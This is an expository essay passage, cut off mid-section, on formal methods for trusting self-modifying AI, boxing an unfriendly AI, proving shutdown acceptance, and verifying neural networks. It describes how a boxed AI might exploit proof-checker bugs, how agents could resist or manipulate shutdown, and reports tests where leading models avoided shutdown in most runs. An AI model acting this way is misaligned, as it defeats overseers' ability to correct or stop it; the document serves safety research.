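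### Ways around the theorem

One repair gives each successor a weaker theory. The series starts with a theory T₀. Adding the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P gives T₁, and T₂ is formed from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ includes the assumption that T₉₉ is reliable. After a hundred handovers, the last AI uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor. The designers could allow a billion handovers by starting a billion steps above T₀. But the theories would still become weaker as the AIs became more capable, and no AI in the series could approve a successor that used the same theory as itself.

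*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 paper in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a better kind of agent, one that would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

One of its constructions, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent in the series use the same theory. The theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an extra rule: if the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1. This rule is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the rule has no effect. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, then the rule is also correct when κ is 6, because its conclusions are then only about 5. The same reasoning works from any number to the next, so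 it covers every number from 0 up.

Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that no harm will follow for κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and follows the same rule. The first agent can't conclude that the successor will be safe for κ steps, but it can conclude this for κ − 1 steps. Adding its own step gives κ, which is what it had to prove. Since κ could be any number, the agents are in fact safe for any finite number of steps, although no agent in the series can prove this. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because the theory would then prove its own consistency.

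This works for a goal of avoiding harm, because an agent can divide the goal into steps. Goals of getting something done eventually are harder to handle. Yudkowsky described an agent that has to press a button at some point and fully trusts an identical successor. The agent reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can leave the job for later. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. This procrastination paradox shows that an agent can trust its successors too much as well as too little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded their constructions as partial solutions, and left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions under uncertainty.

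### Trust based on probability

Real agents are uncertain about most things, and the philosopher and AI researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Step 2 of the proof combines two statements that T proves to get a third. If we replace "T proves" with "the agent is at least 90% confident", the step fails, because two statements that are each 90% probable may guarantee only an 80% probability for a conclusion that depends on both. However, each handover may then again carry some chance of error, which a proof was supposed to remove.

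Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, provided that it has only approximate information about them. The sentence S, "this system gives S a probability below 1", shows why exact information causes a contradiction. If the system gave S a probability of 0.9 and had exact information about this, it could infer that S was true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gave S a probability of exactly 1 and had exact information about that, it could infer that S was false. In their solution, the system gives S a probability of 1. It also gives probability 1 to the statements that S's probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but not to the statement that it is exactly 1.

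That result showed that such probabilities exist but gave no practical way to compute them. In *seeking collaborators*, a late-2024 call for applicants, Abram Demski says this approach and a related one, reflective oracles, assume a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had wanted an agent to trust a successor it could not predict, a requirement they named the Vingean principle.

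Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit the algorithm if its present prices ignored the prices it expected to set later, so in the long run it comes to rely on its own later probabilities. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 80%, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 80% or more now.

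Logical induction lets an agent trust its future beliefs, but a self-modifying agent also needs to trust its future decisions. The guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the algorithm takes to approach it, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on any but very small problems. Demski reports a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction and hopes to improve on it considerably.

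### Recent tiling theorems

Demski says he has "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". He thinks it is better to prove properties of the system overall than to try to prove a safety condition for every action, and that agents which maximise expected value are a better model. At the end of 2024, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for agents of this kind. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The agents use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, so they choose what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

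A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how updating on what it sees can give an agent a reason to rewrite itself. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 only if it predicts you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. If such an agent knew about the game beforehand, it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

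In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding in advance what it will do in every situation it could meet. Demski and colleagues assume that reward depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-rewriting then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They consider this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single enormous calculation, and no later version has to make a decision that an earlier one must trust.

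The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but lets an agent fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told each time which press this is. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green. So it presses red, although it would choose to rewrite itself to press green both times if it could.

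To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. The tiling theorem follows from this assumption, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They also try narrower assumptions, such as that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as any choice it could force on itself now. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this by letting the expectation be wrong by at most ε, in which case no self-modification looks better by more than ε. For the agent to become fully stable, learning would have to reduce ε to zero for all pairs of situations at once, and the note does not establish that it will.

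*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a design for a self-improving system that requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than exact self-verification.

These results are a real advance over an agent that could not approve its own copy, but they depend heavily on their assumptions. They also hold for any utility function, including a terrible one.

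### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can also create trust between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

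When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate, even though each seems to need the other to decide first. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves P, then each program can find the proof it needs, so both cooperate and P is true. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves P, and so both programs cooperate. Neither needs to check that the other is a copy, and as long as T proves only true statements, no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. Researchers have since checked the argument by computer.

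FairBot determines what its opponent will do in one game without any information about the opponent's goals. "Cooperate" is also exactly defined, as one of two possible outputs. Friendliness is far harder to define, and an untrusted AI might exploit any looseness in the definition.

### A friendliness proof from a boxed AI

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed using an unfriendly AI to build a friendly one. He imagined that someone has the code of a self-improving AI, Hal, which is probably dangerous but clever enough to design a friendly AI. They would run Hal in a box and accept from it only the code of a program that passes an automatic test of friendliness.

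The box relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program and get an encrypted result. Without the key, nobody can tell from the computation what the program is doing. Hal could not send a signal by heating the processor in some pattern, because any detectable effect of its thoughts on the outside world would break the encryption. After a fixed time, the operators destroy Hal and run the friendliness test on its encrypted output. They decrypt a single bit to learn whether the new program passed. If it did, they run it under encryption too, and decrypt only the message it produces. Christiano guessed that the methods of the time would make Hal run a couple of billion times slower, though he expected large improvements.

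Many readers objected to the box. Christiano answered that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine".

The test can require Hal to supply a proof and then check that each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Without a proof, the test would have to decide from scratch whether an arbitrary program was friendly, which would be hopeless. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. In the comments on Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a reader noted that checking an n-bit proof takes about n steps, while trying every possible proof up to that length takes about n × 2ⁿ. For a 100-bit proof, that is 100 steps against about 10³², and at a billion steps a second the search would take some four million billion years. A clever prover, such as today's AI theorem provers, does not search blindly, but the checker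 can be simple however clever the prover is.

The checker still needs a formal definition of friendliness. Christiano thought the real question was whether people could write one in a language that would let a superhuman AI find a proof. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. One reader imagined equations whose solutions would all be code for a friendly AI. We might not be able to solve them, but we could easily check Hal's solution. The reader admitted that the hard part would be writing the equations. Others discussed having the AI write a textbook on friendliness theory instead. One reader would not have trusted such a textbook even from well-meaning human experts, because he or she thought the problem was choosing the axioms rather than proving the theorems.

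In the first comment on the original post, Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that there would ever be a time when people could verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence but could not yet build a friendly AI directly. The proof methods he had in mind were meant to preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers through a billion self-modifications. Verifying a finished AI from a hostile source would require much stronger methods. Christiano replied that people were also very unlikely to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one, and that if both claims were right, "then we are in trouble".

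### A prover that looks for mistakes

A small flaw in the test matters much more when the prover is hostile. Suppose one in a billion programs that meet the formal definition of friendliness is dangerous. If we chose one of these programs at random, it would almost certainly be safe, but Hal can search for a dangerous one and submit it with a valid proof. One reader of Christiano's post wrote that the test must have no false positives, "since you have a transhuman looking for pathologically bad cases".

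Hal could also exploit a bug in the checker to get a false proof accepted. It would look for flaws like the bug in Lean that Trail of Bits described, which let through a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Honest mathematicians rarely come across such bugs, so years of use would be only weak evidence that none remain.

One suggestion was to use several checkers. If two independent checkers each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw that Hal can exploit, the chance that Hal can fool both is 25%, and with ten checkers it is about 0.1%. Another reader doubted that anyone could know that the flaws were independent. Errors in the definition of friendliness certainly wouldn't be independent, because all ten checkers would be testing for the same wrong property.

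Christiano later commented that he still thought the cryptography was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

Even with a correct definition, no checker could judge every program. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as multiplying correctly.

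*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AIs that modify themselves. A gate is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed update. For any gate, someone can write an update that first runs the gate on the update's own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. Adding coin flips to the gate doesn't help if its error rate must stay at or below one third, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible flips and become a gate with no errors. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such an update harder to write, but a proposer that sees enough of the gate's decisions can learn to predict them.

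A second AI that supervises the first has the same limitation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* considers a tower of supervisors that can all modify themselves. No general procedure can decide, at any level of the tower, whether a supervisor will still certify correctly after its next modification. If someone rechecks a system only after it has changed, the new version is already acting during the check.

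But a gate can be reliable if we let it reject some good programs. Suppose we want programs that only output even numbers. We could accept only those whose last line doubles a whole number and outputs the result. Then we need to check only that line, however complicated the rest of the program is. This rule rejects many other programs that only output even numbers, but anyone who wants to pass can write a program in the required form.

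Christiano made the same point about friendliness. Any theory that allows people to prove even one AI friendly gives them a test for some restricted class of programs. In Yudkowsky's approach, for example, a proof might start from a program known to be friendly and list changes that each preserve friendliness. Hal would have to submit a program from the restricted class. This answers the objection from Rice's theorem much as the chip analogy did, but it doesn't settle whether the class contains any program capable enough to be useful.

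Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a self-improving program, works in a similar way. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires such proofs never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but that it fails to accept infinitely many good ones. The Löbian obstacle is more serious because it prevents an agent from approving even the simplest successor.

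Moser and colleagues also consider gates that judge an update only by what it does within a time limit. The troublesome update no longer works, because running the gate would take it past the limit. Such a gate can be completely reliable about the time-limited score and still accept a series of updates that make the system worse. For example, a program might solve all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly to count, and so score 0. Each update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After ten updates its score has risen to 10, but it can solve only 10 of the 20 tasks. Every decision by the gate was correct by its own measure, and nobody was trying to deceive it. They suggest occasional checks with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

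### Goals that are easy to instil and goals that are easy to check

Armstrong and colleagues described a trade-off between how easily people can give an AI a motivation and how easily they can check it. Trainers can reward an AI for thousands of kind acts without defining kindness, but the resulting motivation is hard to check because there is no written goal to inspect. An explicit utility function in the code is easy to check but hard to write, because someone must first define kindness mathematically.

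Christiano's plan tries to get around this by having Hal do the difficult programming. Hal could come from training and have motivations that nobody understands, as long as people can check the program it hands over. But people must write the definition of friendliness themselves, because they would have nothing to check Hal's definition against.

Tiling theorems also belong on the explicit side of the trade-off. Demski expects the work on logical uncertainty to deal mainly with AIs whose values are "entirely pinned down in a strong sense", and says it could succeed completely without giving much insight into how humans can trust an AI. A commenter suggested studying systems whose algorithm nobody knows, and counted current deep learning among them. Demski was more pessimistic about this, because without knowing the algorithm we can't rule out that the system contains inner agents with their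 own views about how it should improve itself.

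## Proving that an AI will accept shutdown

Nobody has defined friendliness precisely enough to prove that an AI has it, so some researchers have tried to prove the narrower claim that an AI will let people switch it off. People who can always stop an AI can correct its mistakes, including mistakes in its goals. Stopping when someone presses a button also looks much easier to define than being good for people.

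*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is easy for a program like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which can't interfere with its off switch. A more capable agent might be able to interfere, and most goals would give it a reason to because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, an agent can't achieve its goal after it has been shut down.

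### A button and two utility functions

The best-known attempt to solve the problem uses utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have a reason to seize the explosives or the person, unless it were indifferent to whether the person pressed the detonator.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned this into a small mathematical model. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. In the model, the agent takes a first action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and takes a final action a₂. It has a normal utility function N, the programmers' untrusted first attempt at stating their goals, and a shutdown utility function S that rewards shutting down. The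 obvious design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does.

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse, and N counts the parcels it ships. If someone presses the button, S gives it 10 points for stopping and none for carrying on. There is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By giving up 5 parcels, the AI can block the button, which makes a press much less likely, or build a device to press it, which makes a press much more likely. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. The table shows what happens with this reward, with a reward of 1,000, and with a correction.

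| First action | Chance of a press | Parcels shipped if no press | Expected utility, S = 10 | Expected utility, S = 1,000 | Expected utility with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 100 | 55 | 550 | 100 |
| Block the button | 10% | 95 | 86.5 | 185.5 | 95 |
| Build the pressing device | 90% | 95 | 18.5 | 909.5 | 95 |

With a reward of 10, the AI blocks the button. With 1,000, it builds the device. A reward of 100 would work here, but only until the AI won a large contract and expected to ship 500 parcels. Soares and colleagues therefore add a term f that adjusts itself to the agent's prospects:

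U = N if nobody presses the button
U = S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it
f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁]

Here E[N | no press; a₁] is the value of N that the agent expects if it takes action a₁ and nobody presses the button. If the warehouse AI leaves the button alone, f is 100 − 10 = 90, so a press gives it 10 + 90 = 100, the same as it would get without a press. If it blocks the button, f is 85 and it gets 95 either way, which is 5 less than it gets by leaving the button alone.

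Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this utility function shuts down when it observes that the shutdown button has been pressed. They also prove that it won't give up any N, however little, merely to change the chance of a press.

### What indifference fails to secure

The same proof shows that the agent will not give up anything to keep the button working. Before it observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises N and believes nobody will ever press the button. If the wire to the button breaks and mending it would mean delivering one fewer parcel, the warehouse AI leaves the wire broken.

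The AI also fails to pass the shutdown mechanism on to other machines. Suppose it writes software for its forklifts, and making them obey the button would mean one fewer parcel. To discourage the AI from leaving out the shutdown code, the programmers have made S subtract a million points if the forklifts keep running after a press. But the correction cancels this penalty. Without the code, f becomes 100 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,100, so the AI still expects 100 points if somebody presses the button, compared with 99 if it includes the code. It therefore leaves the code out, however large the penalty is.

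Indifference can even give the agent a reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

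*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that satisfy the five conditions Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown problem, and a sixth. It also describes a case in which an agent provably meets every condition but is still less corrigible than people would like. So the conditions don't fully capture what people want from a shutdown button.

### Ranking obedience above the task

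A different design puts obedience ahead of everything else. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five separate utilities and adds them with decreasing weights. They reward it for:

1. waiting for a human's permission before acting,
2. keeping the off switch working,
3. telling the truth,
4. avoiding irreversible effects,
5. doing its task.

The weights have to be far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task utility is between −1 and 1. An assistant that waits for permission scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, does as much irreversible damage as the scale allows, and fails at the task. An assistant that acts without permission scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better. The argument works only because the task utility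 has a limit. If the task could be worth 1,000 points, the assistant might do better by acting at once.

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Much of this is built into the utilities, since the first utility directly rewards asking for permission. The proof confirms that the other four can't override this reward.

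An assistant that accepts shutdown may still do no good. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, because an assistant can ask permission for a harmful plan and a careless person can grant it. To show that people benefit, he assumes a vigilant human, who refuses whenever the available information makes acting look worse than stopping. He also assumes that shutting down at the start would do no harm on average.

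A second theorem covers many rounds and allows for utilities that a network has learned imperfectly. It bounds the chance that the assistant ever acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible. However, it requires a limit on the largest error in the learned utilities over every possible history, which is a severe condition because testing reveals errors only in the histories sampled.

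The theorem also requires the agent to be extremely short-sighted. Let γ be the present value of one point of reward received a step later, and let M be the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the limit on its utility. Nayebi assumes that each of three safety margins is larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ). One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. At such values, the bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each step, and over ten steps it multiplies the error by more than 400 million. The theorem therefore gives almost no assurance about an agent that plans ahead.

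Nayebi covers successors by assuming that every new agent the assistant creates inherits the same five utilities. An attacker could overwrite these utilities, so he also asks whether an inspector could tell whether an arbitrary agent will misbehave. No procedure can do this for every agent, as Rice's theorem would suggest. Someone could build an agent that runs a program and misbehaves only if the program finishes, and no general method can tell whether a program will finish.

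Nayebi proves that a randomised check can answer the question efficiently if the inspector asks only whether the agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps. The check can also keep the agent's weights secret from the inspector. He suggests a limit of thousands of tokens (pieces of text), as in current safety tests. But a check based on sampled runs is close to black-box testing, and would almost certainly miss a very rare failure.

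### An agent that ignores how long it will run

Thornley's proposal changes the agent's preferences instead of adding rewards for obedience. With an ordinary utility function, an agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it improves slightly. If the agent values a short run and a long run equally, one extra paperclip in the long run gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

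People can lack a preference between two options even after one of them is slightly improved. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint, although you always take mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores for the three flavors can represent these choices, and decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but chooses at random between lives of different lengths.

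In practice an agent can rarely choose its length outright. It can only change the odds. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

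An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent, which has preferences only between same-length trajectories, compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips whether it runs for one step or two, so it allows shutdown.

Thornley proves that an agent won't resist shutdown if some way of allowing it is at least as good as resisting for every length of time the agent might run, and better for at least one. The proof assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. It also assumes that the agent gives every length some chance whatever it does, which he argues is true of any competent agent. The result holds for almost any goal, including a bad one such as making paperclips.

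The proof doesn't cover resistance that takes no extra effort. A paperclip maker might happen to build its factory on top of the shutdown button, and Thornley proposes having several buttons to prevent this. An agent might also treat having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect many more paperclips in that case. He thinks such an agent would put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Agents that can commit themselves in advance can also still choose actions because they are evidence of good outcomes, even if they don't cause them.

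A POST agent is reckless because it disregards its own future. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it keeps running, but stealing gives it a 99% chance of being caught and shut down. On average, honest work earns the user $100 and theft earns $3. The agent still steals, because theft earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

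Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes agents perform worse. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent longer to collect coins, a POST agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect.

### What "shut down", "manipulate" and "successor" mean

All these proofs treat shutdown as a simple event, such as a particular action or a state that the agent never leaves. Soares and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. If an AI is putting up a building when the signal comes, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby. Taking the building down safely could require parts of the AI to keep running for days. A usable definition of shutdown has to specify whether the AI should stop immediately or keep running until the building is safely down.

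Manipulation is hard to define. Designers could penalize an agent for deceiving its programmers, but if the agent still gains from misleading them, it would look for ways to do so that the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want an agent that has no reason to mislead people. Thornley points out that whether an act counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. For example, an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying its user isn't.

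A successor can be a copy of the agent, a new program or software for a forklift. In Nayebi's model, creating a successor is a labelled action, so it is clear when the inheritance rule applies. A real agent might create one without that label, by writing an ordinary-looking script that calls another AI. Thornley argues, but doesn't prove, that a POST agent will probably make successors mostly by copying itself, because copying is easy and a capable successor without POST would need separate training.

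### Whether control is easier to specify than good values

The case for control is strongest for POST. Stating the condition requires a clock and a definition of the shutdown signal, but nothing about human welfare. If the builders get POST right the first time, they can get everything else about the agent's goals wrong and try again. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends a goal that is even simpler to state, namely to be shut down. If an AI with this goal escaped control and reached its off switch, it would press the switch. The obvious danger is that an AI without access to the switch would threaten or harm people until they pressed it, though Goldstein considers this less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

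However, making an agent useful as well as easy to stop still requires judgments about values. People must decide how much work an AI should give up to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues note that "at all costs" is a bad answer, because the AI might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Nayebi's design requires a measure of which side effects matter, and his proof of benefit depends on people being able to tell a bad plan from a good one.

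Thorstad thinks an AI with reasonably good values might not need a special mechanism to make it accept shutdown. Thornley's 2024 theorems assume that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that respects people's wishes would care about interfering, and would also take an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. But shutdown would then depend on the AI's values, and the button was meant to protect people if those values turned out to be bad. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and decides to drug them. It might learn from their protests which drug works best, but it would still resist being turned off.

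Control seems much easier to specify than friendliness. Researchers have written several precise versions of it and found flaws in them by calculation, whereas nobody has written a definition of friendliness that could be tested in this way. But the versions of control that rely least on a theory of value also guarantee the least. For example, a POST agent may steal, and a person must notice and press the shutdown button to stop it.

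### Trained models have rules instead

To use the proof about indifference, an inspector would have to find N, S and f inside the AI and confirm that they determine what it does. No one can identify any part of a trained language model as its utility function. Thornley avoids this problem by defining preferences as patterns of choice, so a model can satisfy POST without containing any particular component. But an inspector can then check POST only by offering the model choices and seeing what it picks, which is black-box testing.

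*Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes an attempt to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to satisfy POST. The training reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and both models learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs. The researchers then gave them a new kind of choice, in which a model could do slightly worse work to get a better chance of running longer. Training cut Qwen's average probability of taking this offer from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The theorem requires a probability of zero, so it doesn't yet apply to either model.

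Developers of commercial models mostly state acceptance of shutdown as a rule of conduct. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Telling a model to accept shutdown doesn't always work. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and others, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated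 the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, or why. Thorstad reasonably concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But these tests used a single harmless task, so they can't show how a model would respond if it had a strong reason to keep running.

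## Proving properties of trained networks and of their interpretations

A trained network is an exact calculation, even though nobody can point to a utility function inside it. Programs called neural-network verifiers can prove statements about that calculation, usually that every input in one range gives an output in another. Researchers have mostly used them to check small networks, such as ones that help aircraft avoid collisions. In 2026, two groups used them to check explanations of how networks work.

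### How a verifier works

The two-unit network that computes the distance between its inputs is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)
h₂ = ReLU(y − x)
output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the range of each number in the network from the ranges of the numbers before it.

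1. The smallest possible value of x − y is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. The same goes for y − x.
2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The output can't reach 2, because x − y and y − x would both have to equal 1. Interval propagation doesn't rule this out because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't track that both units depend on the same inputs.

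We get a tighter bound by splitting on whether h₁ is active, meaning that ReLU passes its number through unchanged. The output is x − y if h₁ is active and y − x otherwise. Neither can exceed 1, so the property holds.

Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers try to avoid splitting by using tighter bounds. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The output of our network is therefore at most (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2, which equals 1 because x and y cancel. Unlike the intervals, the lines preserve the connection between the two units. In a deeper network, the linear bounds are usually somewhat loose at every layer, so the best verifiers combine them with splitting and drop a case as soon as its bounds settle whether the property holds there.

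A verifier is sound if its answers are never wrong, so when it reports that a property holds, no input in the range breaks it. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete. For example, it may compute an upper bound of 2 on the output, which leaves open whether the output can exceed 1.5.

### The aircraft networks

Early verifiers could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks with 300. These were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which engineers were considering replacing with 45 networks that took up less than 3 megabytes.

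Each network has six hidden layers and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five possible pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. An earlier method of certifying the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice in other encounters.

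Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
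| Intruder near and approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation | The advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network checked |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real fault, which took the verifier about 11 hours to find. The network disagreed with the original table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. People could tell the two kinds of failure apart because they already knew what good advice looked like.

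Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex method is sound, but they acknowledged that the program lacked that guarantee because it used rounded arithmetic for speed.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause.

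If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check this clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

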